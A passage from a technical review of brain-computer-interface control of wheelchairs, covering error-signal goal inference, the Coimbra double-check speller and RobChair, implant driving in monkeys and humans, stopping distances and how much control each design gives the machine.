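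After half an hour of calibration, four people each steered to five fixed goals and five of their own choice. All 40 attempts succeeded, although the detector read only about three-quarters of the steps correctly. The fixed goals took 25 steps on average and the chosen ones 21. A cursor moving at random would need about 150 steps.

The method looks less efficient if each step is a movement of a wheelchair. The five fixed goals were four squares away on average by the shortest route, so reaching one took five steps, including the signal at the end. The cursor took five times as many because it had to make wrong moves to learn from the user's objections. On a screen these moves take a few seconds, but a chair would carry its user back and forth until the software had identified the goal. Iturrate and colleagues also give a time of about 19 seconds, which counts only the stretches of EEG that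 the detector used. Participants waited 81 seconds on average for the fixed goals and 67 for the others.

Wang, Chen and Lin, working in Sydney, replaced the formula with a neural network that learned by trial and error (*Error-related potential-based shared autonomy via deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, 2022). A simulated robot searched an 11-by-11 grid for a target it could detect only from an adjacent square. The user could see the whole grid. The network received the detector's latest reading, the robot's last move and the squares already visited, and had a memory for earlier steps.

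Training took thousands of runs, too many to do with people wearing EEG caps, so the researchers simulated the detector as a yes or no that was wrong a set share of the time. When the readings were only 70% accurate, a network trained on perfect readings needed about 40 steps, and one trained on unreliable readings needed about 27. With readings less than 80% accurate, the network learned to wait until it was more confident before changing direction, instead of changing after one error reading. Perrin and colleagues had programmed much the same policy by hand with their threshold.

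Wang and colleagues found in simulation that the error signal was useful only if the detector was at least 70% accurate. Of the 16 people they recruited, seven fell short of that accuracy and two others dropped out because of battery trouble, which left seven for the live test. Each did 19 searches on an open grid and 19 on a grid with obstacles, with a limit of 60 steps.

| Grid | People, with EEG | Simulated robot, no error signal | Simulated robot, signal 70% accurate | Simulated robot, signal 80% accurate |
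|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 81.2% | 79.7% | 83.2% | 95.9% |
| With obstacles | 85.0% | 69.4% | 76.7% | 94.2% |

The percentages are the share of searches that found the target in time. On the open grid, people found it in 108 of 133 searches, and a robot that ignored them would be expected to find it in about 106. With obstacles, where a fixed search pattern works less well, people found it in 113 searches against an expected 92, which is a real gain. The baseline comes entirely from simulation, because nobody did the searches without EEG for comparison.

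Half of the 14 people with usable data had error signals too hard to read for the method to help them, even though they were healthy. The error response also shrank over the first four wrong moves in a row, which undermines the assumption that every objection is equally easy to detect.

### Whether either idea reached a wheelchair

Neither idea seems to have reached an occupied wheelchair by 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In *Semi-Autonomous Navigation of an Assistive Robot Using Low Throughput Interfaces* (2009), Perrin names powered wheelchairs as the main intended use but tests the system on a simple wheeled robot. Iturrate and colleagues wrote that they were applying their method to real devices such as mobile robots. Wang and colleagues called their live test a "real-world" study, but the robot was a marker on a screen, and they expected everyday distractions to make it difficult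 to keep the detector above 70%.

*Feasibility of Embodied Dynamics Based Bayesian Learning for Continuous Pursuit Motion Control* (2025) lists past uses of EEG responses to outside events in navigation: choosing destinations, confirming a trajectory, and giving simple commands such as left or stop. Confirming a trajectory, which Hamad and colleagues did in 2017, comes closest to a robot proposing a turn that the user can only reject. The list does not include inferring a goal from a series of error signals. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) finds that earlier work on robots mostly treats the error signal as a simple trigger for correction, and that many systems need calibration for each user.

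The dialogue doesn't depend on EEG. The 2010 paper suggests that a user could reject proposals with a head switch or a sip, and the same update rule would work with that interface's error rates. If a switch read both answers correctly 98% of the time, one answer would change the odds by a factor of 49, and the robot at the four-way crossing would turn left after three proposals in 94% of dialogues. Nobody appears to have tested that version on a wheelchair either, although it needs no new sensor on the user's body and no calibration of brain signals.

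## Cancelling a command on an error signal and checking the cancellation: the Coimbra experiments

When software cancels a correct command because of a false alarm, the user sees a new mistake and may respond with another error signal. Aniana Cruz, Gabriel Pires and Urbano Nunes of the University of Coimbra use this second signal to check automatic corrections. They tested the method on a speller, a program for choosing letters by P300, and not on a wheelchair. The same group has also built a P300 wheelchair, RobChair, whose navigation software instead deals with misread commands by rejecting any that the chair can't carry out where it is.

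### Two error signals for one letter

The speller in *Mental state monitoring for improving the Brain-Computer Interface robustness* (Cruz, 2020) flashes 28 symbols one at a time and picks the one with the strongest P300 response. It shows the user this symbol and records one second of EEG. If the software finds no error signal, it keeps the symbol. If it finds one, it shows the runner-up from the P300 selection and records another second of EEG. If it finds a second error signal, it restores the first symbol rather than trying a third. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement.

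The error detector also uses the EEG response that led to the choice. When the speller picks a wrong letter, the EEG after that letter's flashes usually resembles a P300 only partly. In recordings from ten people, adding this information raised the detector's average accuracy from 84.5% to 91.7%, with errors and correct letters weighted equally.

Nine healthy people and one tetraplegic man took part. The man, injured at C4/C5, could move his hands slightly and drove a powered wheelchair. Each participant spelled for about two hours to produce enough mistakes to train the detector. Two of the healthy people left after this session, so eight people tested the corrections.

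The first detector caught 92% of the wrong letters and raised false alarms on 12% of the right ones. The second caught 86% of the wrong replacements but rejected 27% of the right ones. Cruz had trained it only on responses to the first display, and responses to the second display had a somewhat different shape.

In *Double ErrP Detection for Automatic Error Correction in an ERP-Based BCI Speller*, Cruz, Pires and Nunes conclude that the method can improve both reliability and speed. The gain in speed depends on the pause length used for the speller without correction. They allowed four seconds after every letter in both conditions, but the original speller, which had no error check, paused for only 2.5 seconds. The last column of the table recalculates the uncorrected results with the shorter pause, assuming the same accuracy.

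| | With correction | No correction, 4 s pause | No correction, 2.5 s pause (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters correct | 89.9% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Bits per minute | 14.2 | 12.8 | 14.1 |
| Letters per minute, allowing for errors | 2.92 | 2.54 | 2.81 |

With the shorter pause, the gain in bits per minute almost disappears, but accuracy still improves, and accuracy would matter more on a wheelchair. The tetraplegic man's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 79.6%.

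### When the second check helps

The eight people spelled 1,406 letters, and the first detector flagged 339 of them. Combining Cruz's totals for the two detectors with each person's accuracy before and after correction shows what happened to those 339.

| First alarm | Replacement letter | Second reading | Final letter | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Right | Correct: no error | Right | 88 |
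| True | Right | Wrong: error | Wrong, as at first | 19 |
| True | Wrong | Correct: error | Wrong, as at first | 68 |
| True | Wrong | Wrong: no error | Wrong, but a different letter | 14 |
| False | Wrong | Correct: error | Right, restored | 131 |
| False | Wrong | Wrong: no error | Wrong, a right letter lost | 19 |

The second check helps only after a false first alarm, when the software has replaced a correct letter. False first alarms made up 150 of the 339 alarms, and the second check undid 131 of those replacements. After a true alarm, the second check can't improve the result, because a false second alarm brings the mistake back if the replacement is right, and the letter stays wrong either way if the replacement is wrong.

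Across all letters, the method repaired 88 and spoiled 19, raising accuracy from 85.4% to 90.3%. If the software had accepted every replacement, it would have repaired 107 and spoiled 150, and accuracy would have fallen to 82.4%.

To generalise this, let A be the accuracy before correction, h the first detector's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. Let r be the chance that the replacement is right after a true alarm, f₂ the chance that the second reading rejects a right replacement, and h₂ the chance that it catches a false first alarm. Correction raises accuracy if

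(1 − A) · h · r · (1 − f₂) > A · f · (1 − h₂).

With a single check, h₂ and f₂ are zero. The condition is then stricter than the break-even rule for reversing a left or right turn, because a speller's second choice is often wrong too (r was only 57% in this experiment). At the rates measured here, a single check would help only below an accuracy of about 81%, while the double check would help up to about 96%. The most accurate participant began at 95.8%, close to that limit. The first detector flagged 44 of this person's correct letters, the second check restored 43 of them, and the final accuracy was still 95.8%.

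Cruz later cut error training from two hours to ten minutes by making the speller decide after only two rounds of flashes, so that it got 41% of the letters wrong. Five of the healthy participants returned for this test. Their accuracy rose from 85.4% to 88.7%, which was not statistically significant. One person's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 77.0%, and for this person the second detector was right only 52% of the time, so correction can add errors when that detector performs poorly.

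### A chair that needs commands only at junctions

RobChair's screen shows seven options: forward, back, left, right, stop, toilet and help. The researchers mark decision points on a map of the building, at places where the chair could go more than one way. Between these points, the chair drives itself and steers around obstacles that its laser scanner detects. At each decision point it slows down so the user has time to give a command.

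The collaborative controller links the user's occasional commands to this navigation software in two steps. It first checks whether the command is possible, and discards it if not, for example when the user signals left in a corridor with no opening on the left. Otherwise, it picks the nearest suitable goal in that direction, and the planner drives the chair there. If the controller finds no reachable goal, the chair stops. The user must confirm a named destination, such as the toilet, before the chair sets off. Perdigão rebuilt the navigation software in *Collaborative-Control based Navigation of Mobile Human-Centered Robots* (2014) and provided for three situations in which the chair can offer path options: an unexpected obstacle, a fork and a deadlock.

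The controller catches a wrong command only when the command is impossible to carry out. If the P300 system reads "right" instead of "left" at a crossing where both ways are open, the chair turns right.

In the self-paced mode, users can rest between commands by relaxing and ignoring the options, even while looking at the screen. As on the Singapore chair, the software issues a command only if an option's P300 score passes a threshold. EEG recorded at rest looked much like the response to unwanted options, so the researchers did not need to record rest periods for training. They set each person's threshold to keep false commands as rare as possible while missing fewer than 10% of real ones. Cruz considers a false command worse than a missed one, because a user who misses a turn into an open doorway usually gets another chance when the chair is moving slowly.

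The third feature adjusts the time per command. Normally, the software reads each selection after a fixed number of flashing rounds, which the researchers choose for each person. With this feature, it starts checking the scores two rounds before that number and stops as soon as only one option is over the threshold. If the scores remain unclear, it continues for up to two extra rounds.

### Thirteen drivers in an office building

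Cruz, Pires and colleagues (2021), in *A Self-Paced BCI With a Collaborative Controller for Highly Reliable Wheelchair Driving*, tested the chair with seven able-bodied people and six people with severe motor disabilities. Two of the six had cerebral palsy, two had muscular dystrophy, one had a spinal cord injury and one had been born without fully formed limbs. All six still drove powered wheelchairs by joystick, some with great difficulty, so none depended on a BCI. Calibration took about two minutes.

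The first route led from an office to a laboratory through three narrow doorways and past four obstacles. The second, shorter route led from the laboratory to a lift. Each route needed at least five commands. Drivers pressed a switch whenever the BCI misread them, and someone also kept watch from behind the chair.

The able-bodied group then repeated the first route without the self-paced mode, so the BCI issued a command after every round of selection, whether or not the driver wanted one. In the table, wrong commands include misread commands and commands issued while the driver was resting. The last two columns give totals for each group.

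| Condition | Drivers | Commands per person | Time per selection | Selections read correctly | Wrong commands from the BCI | Wrong commands that reached the chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced, fixed time, first route | Able-bodied | 10.3 | 7.1 s | 97.1% | 6 | 0 |
| | Disabled | 15.3 | 6.9 s | 94.7% | 17 | 2 |
| Self-paced, adjustable time, second route | Able-bodied | 16.0 | 6.2 s | 94.5% | 18 | 3 |
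| | Disabled | 14.5 | 6.2 s | 92.7% | 14 | 2 |
| Not self-paced, fixed time, first route | Able-bodied | 73.1 | 7.1 s | 89.1% | 57 | 28 |

The self-paced mode made the biggest difference. It reduced the able-bodied drivers' commands on the first route from 73 to 10, and they rated the mental demand 20 points lower on a 100-point scale. The disabled drivers did almost as well. While they were resting on the first route, the BCI issued a false command about once every four or five minutes. Without its lock, the Singapore chair would have issued one about every 85 seconds.

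The benefit of adjustable time is less clear. Selections were up to a second quicker but slightly less accurate, and everyone completed the two conditions in the same order, on different routes. Both groups also gave two to three times as many commands as the routes required, partly because the chair sometimes falsely detected that it was stuck and stopped, and the user had to give another command to get it moving.

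The controller stopped 48 of the 55 wrong commands in the self-paced runs, but only 29 of 57 without the self-paced mode. Cruz does not explain the difference. The thesis counts the wrong commands that reached the chair but does not describe where they took the users or how long the users needed to recover. The chair scraped lightly against obstacles three times, always with able-bodied drivers.

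The group's headline figure is a driving accuracy above 99%. To calculate it, they counted the wrong commands that reached the chair as a share of all selections, including the many made while the driver was resting. Of the 363 commands in the self-paced runs, 7 were wrong, an accuracy of about 98%. Neither figure includes the 34 commands that the BCI missed, so a chair that ignored its driver would score 100% on the group's measure.

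The University of Coimbra's *New approach for brain-controlled wheelchairs may achieve almost 100% driving accuracy* quotes Pires as saying that the test scenarios were much less complex than a home and that the chair was not ready for commercial use. He added that the electrodes still needed to be easier to fit. The group's *Demo videos* page reports that a participant with cerebral palsy steered an earlier version of the chair remotely because sitting in it was uncomfortable.

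### The double check on a moving chair

The group planned to combine its work on error signals with its work on the wheelchair. Cruz wrote in 2020 that they were adding error signals to the wheelchair, and the wheelchair study was part of B-RELIABLE, a project on automatic error detection. The group's *Publications* page, which runs to January 2023, lists no title that combines the two. It does list a 2022 paper on a new screen interface for choosing the chair's targets, and work that uses error signals in training for people with autism. The closest work elsewhere is the Padua theses by Costaglioli, Bergamini and Cattabriga, who analysed recordings from people driving a real wheelchair, but the chair did not act on the error signals.

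A P300 wheelchair suits the double check in one respect, because the software determines exactly when the user sees a decoded command. It could display "left", wait a second for an error signal and then turn. A chair that kept moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 0.5 m during one such reading and 1 m during two, which is enough to miss a doorway. The chair would therefore have to slow down or stop, and RobChair already slows at decision points. An extra second adds about 14% to a 7-second selection.

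Turning first and checking afterwards would be worse. At the turning speed in Cattabriga's tests, the chair would swing 50 degrees during the first reading. After a false alarm, it would swing 50 degrees back during the second reading and then start the turn again, delaying the user by two seconds. The swinging could also disturb the EEG that the second reading depends on.

The replacement rule would need to change as well. The speller assumes that the user wanted some letter, so the second-best letter is a sensible guess. On RobChair, 39 of the 55 wrong commands came while the driver wanted no command. The second-best command would be wrong too in those cases, so the software would have to offer "no command" as the replacement. When the driver did want to move, the software could choose the best-scoring command among those the controller allows, which should be right more often than the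 speller's second choice.

Even with these changes, the double check might add little to the controller. If the software applied it only to commands the controller had accepted, and it worked as well as it did on the speller, it would repair 43% of the wrong commands (about 3 of the 7) and spoil 1.6% of the roughly 300 correct ones (about 5). It would be more useful on a chair without such a strict controller, or at crossings where every direction is open and the controller has no basis for rejecting a command.

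The double check could still miss goal errors, which may have no clear starting time. If the BCI correctly reads "left" but the controller picks the first of two doors when the user wanted the second, the display shows the right command. The chair could avoid part of this problem by highlighting the chosen door on the screen before moving. This would give the detector a starting time and let the software offer the other door if the detector finds an error. But it would not help a user who sees a reason to stop halfway.

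Cruz did measure how drivers' skin conductance, which rises with sweating, responded when a moving chair went wrong. An operator secretly diverted RobChair once for each driver, and skin conductance rose in 10 of the 11 drivers with usable recordings, including all four disabled drivers. The rise can be detected without knowing when the error happened, but it typically begins one to three seconds after the event and takes another one to three seconds to peak. At 0.5 m/s, the chair would travel 1 to 3 m before the peak. Skin conductance also rose in almost half of the narrow passages, where nothing had gone wrong.

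Cruz suggests that a chair could respond to signs of stress by taking more time over each command, or by letting the navigation software take full control and ignore the user's commands. The second response would be dangerous if the navigation software had caused the stress, because the user could no longer correct it.

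## Driving with a brain implant

EEG electrodes sit outside the skull and pick up only the blurred activity of many neurons at once. A brain implant puts electrodes into the motor cortex, the area that controls voluntary movement, where they can record single neurons firing. If that signal were as good as a joystick's, the chair would not have to infer where the user wants to go, and the user could correct a mistake as quickly as a joystick driver does. Two groups tried driving with implants in monkeys in 2016, and by 2026 a few people with implants had driven powered wheelchairs.

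### The monkey studies

Libedinsky, So and colleagues (2016), in *Independent Mobility Achieved through a Wireless Brain-Machine Interface*, trained two macaques to drive a robotic platform while sitting on it. The monkeys first learned with a joystick, then received implants with 96 and 128 electrodes. Ten times a second, the software sorted the last half second of neural activity into left, right, forward or stop. The motor-imagery chairs with only left and right have no stop command. The monkeys steered without assistance, but the platform slowed when two lasers detected an object within 56 cm and stopped at 18 cm.

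In the main test, a monkey had to turn 90 degrees, drive 2 m forward or stay still for 5 seconds, depending on where a trainer stood with a treat. Libedinsky and colleagues report that brain control resembled joystick control in speed and accuracy, but they give the success rates only in a chart. A trial counted as a success if the monkey arrived within a generous 15 seconds. The platform took 3 seconds to reach its top speed of 0.5 m/s, so a perfect 2 m drive takes about 5.5 seconds and leaves more than 9 seconds to recover from wrong commands.

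The monkeys failed for a month before they could drive by brain control alone. The first decoder, trained on joystick driving, worked as long as they could still move a disconnected joystick. When the researchers took the joystick away, neither monkey could drive. Many neurons had changed how they signalled direction: 22% did so only during brain control, 9% only with the joystick, and 21% in both cases but differently. The researchers then recorded new training data while the software corrected half of the decoder's output. After 10 to 15 minutes of this calibration, both monkeys could drive unaided.

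The calibration assumed that a monkey always wanted to go to the trainer, but one monkey headed for the exit door whenever it was open, apparently to look at the animals in the next room. Such a drive looks like a series of decoding errors when scored against the trainer's position, even if the decoder read every command correctly.

In *Wireless Cortical Brain-Machine Interface for Whole-Body Navigation in Primates*, Rajangam, Tseng and colleagues (2016) gave two rhesus monkeys continuous control of a wheelchair's forward speed and turning without a joystick. At the start of each session, the chair carried the monkey towards a grape about 30 times along wobbly preset routes while the software learned how the neurons responded to the movement. The software then converted the last second of neural activity into a speed of up to 0.28 m/s and a turning rate of up to 46 degrees a second.

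Over several weeks, the median time to reach the grape fell from 43.1 to 27.3 seconds for one monkey and from 49.1 to 34.7 for the other. A straight drive to the grape, about 2 m away, takes 7 seconds at top speed, so even at the end the monkeys took four to five times as long. Poor decoding may partly explain this. During the preset rides, the decoder's estimates of the turning rate explained only 9% and 5% of the variation in the real rate (correlations of 0.30 and 0.22). The monkeys were still steering, because they did significantly worse when the researchers reversed the direction of every command.

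The software stopped the chair at the edge of the driving area and took over parking near the grape. Rajangam and colleagues do not report how often the monkeys needed either kind of help. They excluded seven of 49 sessions from the analysis, three because the monkeys made too few trips and four for technical reasons. In one of the four, the decoder was biased towards negative velocities, and in two, the link to the chair's computer kept failing. The analysis therefore leaves out problems that a person who depended on the chair would have had to deal with.

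### People driving wheelchairs

In June 2025, a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huashan Hospital in Shanghai and several companies gave an implant to a quadriplegic person, who then played computer games with it. According to *Brain-computer interface technology sees broader application, benefiting patients* in People's Daily, people with the team's implants have since operated electric wheelchairs and sent robot dogs to fetch deliveries. Users needed two to three weeks of training to control a cursor or tablet.

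One patient compared driving to controlling a video-game character: "You simply think about where you want to go". This could describe steering the chair or choosing a destination for it to drive to, and only in the second case could the chair choose the wrong destination. The team reported a delay of under 100 ms, during which a chair moving at 0.5 m/s travels less than 5 cm, but that doesn't show how often the decoder picks the wrong direction.

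In July 2026, Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, showed participants in its clinical trial driving powered wheelchairs. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes on more than 100 threads. According to Infobae's *Los chips Neuralink de Elon Musk permiten manejar sillas de ruedas* (2026), the decoder moves a cursor on a screen, and the cursor works like a joystick. Moving it up drives the chair forward, moving it down reverses, and moving it left or right turns the chair. The chair goes faster as the cursor moves further from the centre. When the user relaxes, the cursor returns to the centre and the chair slows to a stop. DonanımHaber's *Neuralink'ten çığır açan başarı* attributes this safety feature to the company.

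The users drove along corridors and outdoor paths while watching live video from a camera on the chair. The video shows the way ahead, so it wouldn't help a user who can't turn their head to see behind them when reversing. Mynet's *Bilim kurgu değil gerçek* adds that electronics convert the cursor commands into signals that a standard wheelchair accepts. One participant found the movement jerky at first but more automatic after a few minutes. They could now sit upright, whereas with the old controls they had often sat slumped forward in pain.

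In June, Canny reported in *Roscommon man helps develop thought-controlled wheelchair after brain implant* that another person with an implant, Eoin Egan, had already helped develop a thought-controlled wheelchair. Egan is based in London and has motor neurone disease.

The table compares what the two monkey studies and the public accounts of the two human systems disclose.

| System | How a wrong command is stopped | Whether sensors step in | What happens if the signal drops | Published figures |
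|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libedinsky and colleagues, macaques | The monkey's activity is decoded as "stop" | Lasers stop the platform 18 cm from objects | Not described | Decoding delay; success rates in a chart only |
| Rajangam and colleagues, rhesus monkeys | The monkey brings the decoded speed to zero | Software stops the chair at the edge of the area | Not described | Trial times |
| Chinese team, people | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Delay only |
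| Neuralink, people | The user relaxes and the cursor returns to the centre | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None for driving |

The accounts of Neuralink's demonstration also don't state the chair's top speed, how many people drove it, how many collisions there were or whether someone walked beside it with a stop switch. Infobae reports that 26 people had received the implant by 22 June. The implant remains experimental, and the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved it.

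### How far the chair travels before it stops

Neuralink (2024) tested its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, on moving a cursor to squares in a grid. He reached 4.6 bits per second in his first session and 8.0 later. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), the company says that able-bodied people reach 8 to 10 with a mouse and that one participant passed 10 within his first week. Eight bits per second is 480 per minute, compared with the 10 that Rupp gives for P300. At 480 bits per minute, selecting one square on Sinyukov and Padır's map would take about 2 seconds instead of a minute and three quarters.

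A choice among four commands carries 2 bits, so it takes about a quarter of a second at 8 bits per second. The macaques' decoder uses a half-second window, so it takes half a second to fully reflect a change of mind. Adding 45 ms of processing and 12 ms for the platform to respond gives 0.56 seconds. The table uses the same 1-second reaction time and 0.5 m/s speed as the earlier stopping table. The 80% success rate for the macaques is assumed, to match the EEG row.

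| Stop command through | Time per attempt | Chance of success | Expected time to stop | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 5 s | 0.8 | 7.25 s | 3.6 m |
| Macaque implant | 0.56 s | 0.8 | 1.7 s | 0.85 m |
| Human implant, 8 bits per second | 0.25 s | near 1 | 1.25 s | 0.63 m |
| Joystick | 0.3 s | near 1 | 1.3 s | 0.65 m |

On these figures, an implant cuts the distance by more than three quarters and performs about as well as a joystick. With the macaques' figures, the time spent undoing errors at 90% accuracy falls from 27 seconds to about 4. A faster decoder would help little, because the chair covers 0.5 m of the remaining distance before the driver notices the error.

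The human figure is optimistic for a wheelchair because it comes from someone concentrating on a cursor, while a driver also has to watch for people and kerbs. The table also leaves out braking distance. If the macaques' platform slowed down as gently as it sped up, it would roll another 0.75 m. Someone who can steer well will also want to go faster. At 2 m/s, a chair would travel 2.5 m in the implant's 1.25 seconds, about two-thirds of the distance for the slow EEG chair.

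Neuralink's chair also stops in a different way from the one the table assumes, since the user can simply relax. The company has not published how the cursor returns to the centre, but a simple model shows what matters. Let x be the cursor's distance from the centre, u the speed at which the decoded signal pushes it outwards and k the strength of the pull back, so that

dx/dt = u − kx.

The chair's speed is proportional to x. When the user relaxes, u falls to zero, the speed decays exponentially, and a chair moving at speed v rolls a further v/k. At 0.5 m/s, that is 0.5 m if k is 1 per second and 0.25 m if k is 2 per second. A larger k stops the chair sooner, but the user has to push harder to keep it moving. Relaxing may also be difficult for someone who is about to hit a wall. Actively pulling the cursor back would stop the chair faster, but pulling it too far would put the chair into reverse.

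### Drift

Random misreadings matter much less when the decoder works this fast. A decoder that makes ten decisions a second and is right 90% of the time makes one wrong decision a second on average. But the macaques' platform could speed up by less than 2 cm/s in a tenth of a second, and the next decision would correct the error. An EEG-controlled wheelchair that misreads one command may follow the wrong command for several seconds.

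Errors that are always in the same direction don't cancel out. Neural recordings change when an electrode shifts or a neuron stops responding, and a decoder trained on the old pattern may then interpret the user's resting activity as a slight push. In the model above, a constant push b leaves the cursor resting at b/k instead of at the centre. If b is a tenth of the signal needed to hold the chair at 0.5 m/s, a relaxed user's chair creeps at 5 cm/s, or 3 m a minute. A dead zone around the centre, where the chair ignores small movements of the cursor, would prevent slow creep but not the movement caused by a larger bias. Rajangam and colleagues' biased session shows that a decoder can already be biased when training ends.

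Both groups working with monkeys dealt with change by recalibrating, and Rajangam's group did so at the start of every session. A wheelchair user would have to do this before getting out of bed or have someone else drive the chair in the meantime. The accounts of the human systems don't include how often their users recalibrate.

The electrodes can last for years. Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) reports on a study of 14 people in the BrainGate trials, who received 20 implants between 2004 and 2019. The longest recordings ran for 7.3 years. On average, the implants picked up single neurons on 35.6% of their electrodes, and that share fell by only 7 percentage points over the recording period. These results weaken one reason Rajangam and colleagues gave in 2016 for preferring bundles of fine wires, which was that recordings from this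 type of implant deteriorate.

Three of the 20 implants lost much of their signal in the first year, which the average doesn't show. The BrainGate researchers tested 14 of the implants for decoding movement, using cursors on a screen, and 11 of those gave useful information throughout. They also found that decoding improves roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so losing half of them lowers quality by about as much as the last doubling raised it. A wheelchair could therefore become gradually harder to drive, with no clear point at which it stops being safe.

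### Movements the user did not mean

An implant keeps recording while the user talks, gestures or thinks about something else. Rajangam and colleagues found that the neurons they recorded also changed their firing when the monkeys reached for the grape, and that during brain control the neurons' activity varied with distance to the grape. The software had already parked the chair by the time a monkey reached out, so the study didn't test whether reaching would have moved it. Libedinsky's decoder was trained to recognize "stop" from monkeys that were sitting still, so it is unclear how it would classify a monkey that was busy with something else.

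News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a speech implant made by Paradromics that records from a brain region used in speaking. The company's chief scientific officer says its recordings distinguish attempted speech, imagined speech and listening. A wheelchair decoder could perhaps learn to separate driving from other mental activity similarly, but those recordings come from one woman's speech area. Neither the Chinese team's nor Neuralink's public accounts include a false-movement rate for people who are talking.

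Users also control other things with the same implant. Neuralink's participants use the cursor to write messages and play games, and the Chinese team connects several devices to one hub. The decoder may not distinguish moving the cursor left to open a message from moving it left to turn the chair. A user who forgets that the chair is connected could turn it by accident, just as a soft puff in the wrong mode moves a robot in the wrong direction. Switching chair control on and off therefore needs to be deliberate and easy to see, but the accounts of the demonstration don't explain how users do it.

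### Losing the signal or the implant

The signal can disappear suddenly if the wireless link fails. Returning the cursor to the centre then stops the chair only if the software treats missing data as a sign that the user has relaxed. If the software repeats the last command instead, the chair keeps driving and the user cannot stop it through the implant. A timer could stop the chair after, say, three missing updates. At ten updates a second and 0.5 m/s, the chair would travel 15 cm before the timer acted. A frozen camera needs a similar check, because the user would be steering by an old picture.

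Losing the implant itself is rarer and far worse. Ian Burkhart, paralysed in a diving accident, got an implant in 2014 that let him move his hand again. When his trial ran short of money, the researchers told him they would have to remove the implant and put it back later, according to Entrevue's *Brain implants in trials*. He kept it until 2021, when it had to be removed because of an infection where the cable entered his skull. He then lost the movement he had regained. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with an implant for epilepsy, had hers removed against her will after the manufacturer went bankrupt.

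None of the 14 people in a 2023 safety report on BrainGate had to have the implant removed because of a side effect, although six serious events were linked to the device or the surgery. Tu (2026) reviewed the safety evidence on implanted BCIs and found it fragmented, with small, sometimes overlapping groups of participants and incomplete long-term follow-up. The reported harms Tu lists include the loss of functions that participants have come to depend on.

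The BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group of trial participants that Burkhart co-founded, published its own recommendations, *OUR BCI* (2026), in November. Entrevue reports that the coalition asks researchers to keep devices working for a reasonable period after a trial, give participants time to prepare for removal and set money aside for this. To prepare, a wheelchair driver would also need to keep a second interface fitted and stay practised with it. Someone who has driven by implant for years may no longer be good at sip-and-puff, and may have lost the breath control or head movement that the older interfaces require.

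## How much authority each design gives the machine

A chair steered through an implant at joystick speed could leave nearly every decision to its user. With slower interfaces, the software has to make some of the decisions, and designs differ in which ones. The table compares these designs. In it, "check" means the part of a design meant to catch a wrong command or movement, such as an error detector, a safety limit, a confirmation or a stop signal.

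| Design | What the machine decides | Default | What stops it | The check misses an error | The check gives a false alarm | Can the user switch the help off through the same interface? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breath correction | Which breath the user meant | Robot waits | Ending the breath | Wrong breath goes through | Right breath has no effect, or a different one | None described |
| Blending with a planner | Speed and turning, mostly near obstacles | Not described | Driver's stop command | Collision | Chair leaves a safe route | None described |
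| REACT | Heading, if the command is unsafe | Stands still, or drives on if latched | Driver's stop command, LUCI's limits | Collision or drop-off | Needless slowing or detour | No, only by a separate button or switch |
| P300 choice with confirmation | Route to the chosen point | Waits, then drives to the point | Nothing until arrival | Trip to the wrong point | User chooses again | None described |
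| P300 choice, immediate start | Movement along a fixed path | Drives on to the destination | Faster EEG signal, proximity sensor | Wrong trip continues | Needless stop, new choice | None described |
| Imagery filtered by the surroundings | Which commands fit the openings | Drives on for up to 10 s | No EEG command | Wrong turn into a real opening | Wanted turn has no effect | None described |
| Imagery with a forward default | Forward motion, steering round obstacles | Drives forward | No EEG command | No check: the turn stands until the user reverses it | No check | None described |
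| Error signal after a turn | Whether the turn stands | Turn stands | Detected error signal | Wrong turn continues | Software cancels or reverses a right turn | None described |
| Proposed turns | Which turn to offer, all driving between junctions | Silence counts as consent | Accepting a proposal to stop | Wrong turn gains support | Wanted turn drops down the list | None described |
| RobChair | Which nearby goal fits the command | Drives on, slowing at decision points | "Stop" chosen by P300 | Unwanted but possible command goes ahead | User must repeat a wanted command | None described |
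| Neuralink's implant | Not disclosed | Slows to a stop | Relaxing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Several of these designs have never carried a driver, among them breath correction, the proposed turns and the correction of turns by error signal.

REACT is the only design in the table with a described way for the driver to switch the help off. An interface that needs help has few commands to spare for refusing it, but the driver could use a slower sequence of selections instead. The Singapore chair unlocks after a sequence of three P300 selections, and its designers estimated one accidental unlocking in 20 hours. A similar sequence for switching off the help would take 45 seconds at 15 seconds per selection, which is tolerable before parking beside a bed but too slow when the chair is already turning the wrong way.

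Some EEG drivers would struggle to get around with the help switched off. In simulation, two of Tonin's three drivers reached less than a third of their waypoints without the obstacle-avoidance software.

What the wheelchair does by default when the user gives no command can transfer as much authority to the machine as the help itself, and it may depend on a single setting in otherwise identical software. Argall's *Modular and Adaptive Wheelchair Automation* describes a robot on a wheelchair base that detects doorways and estimates which one the user is heading for. When the user gives no command, the robot stops under one setting and takes over under another. In one run, the user steered towards one of two adjacent doors and then stopped giving commands, and the software took full control. It would have done the same if the user had paused to rest or to greet someone by the door.

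### Whether a slow interface forces the transfer

The argument for giving the chair so much authority is that the user's input carries less information than driving requires, so the chair must supply the rest.

How many bits the user supplies depends on the interface. Rupp's figures for EEG run from 4 to 12 bits per minute. A sip-and-puff user who gives one command a second, with 90% read correctly, supplies about 82 bits per minute, and Neuralink's first participant reached 480 with a cursor. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant with tetraplegia who set a vehicle's speed and steering remotely with a brain-controlled cursor. With a click added for braking, the participant drove through a virtual town with traffic as proficiently as a control group without motor impairment. The argument's first premise,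 that the user supplies few bits, is false for a user like this.

How much information driving requires depends on what the user has to specify. A driver who picks one of eight directions every second supplies 3 bits a second, or 360 bits over a two-minute trip. RobChair's routes needed at least five commands from a menu of seven, which is 14 bits for the whole trip. A P300 user can supply 14 bits in two minutes, but not 360.

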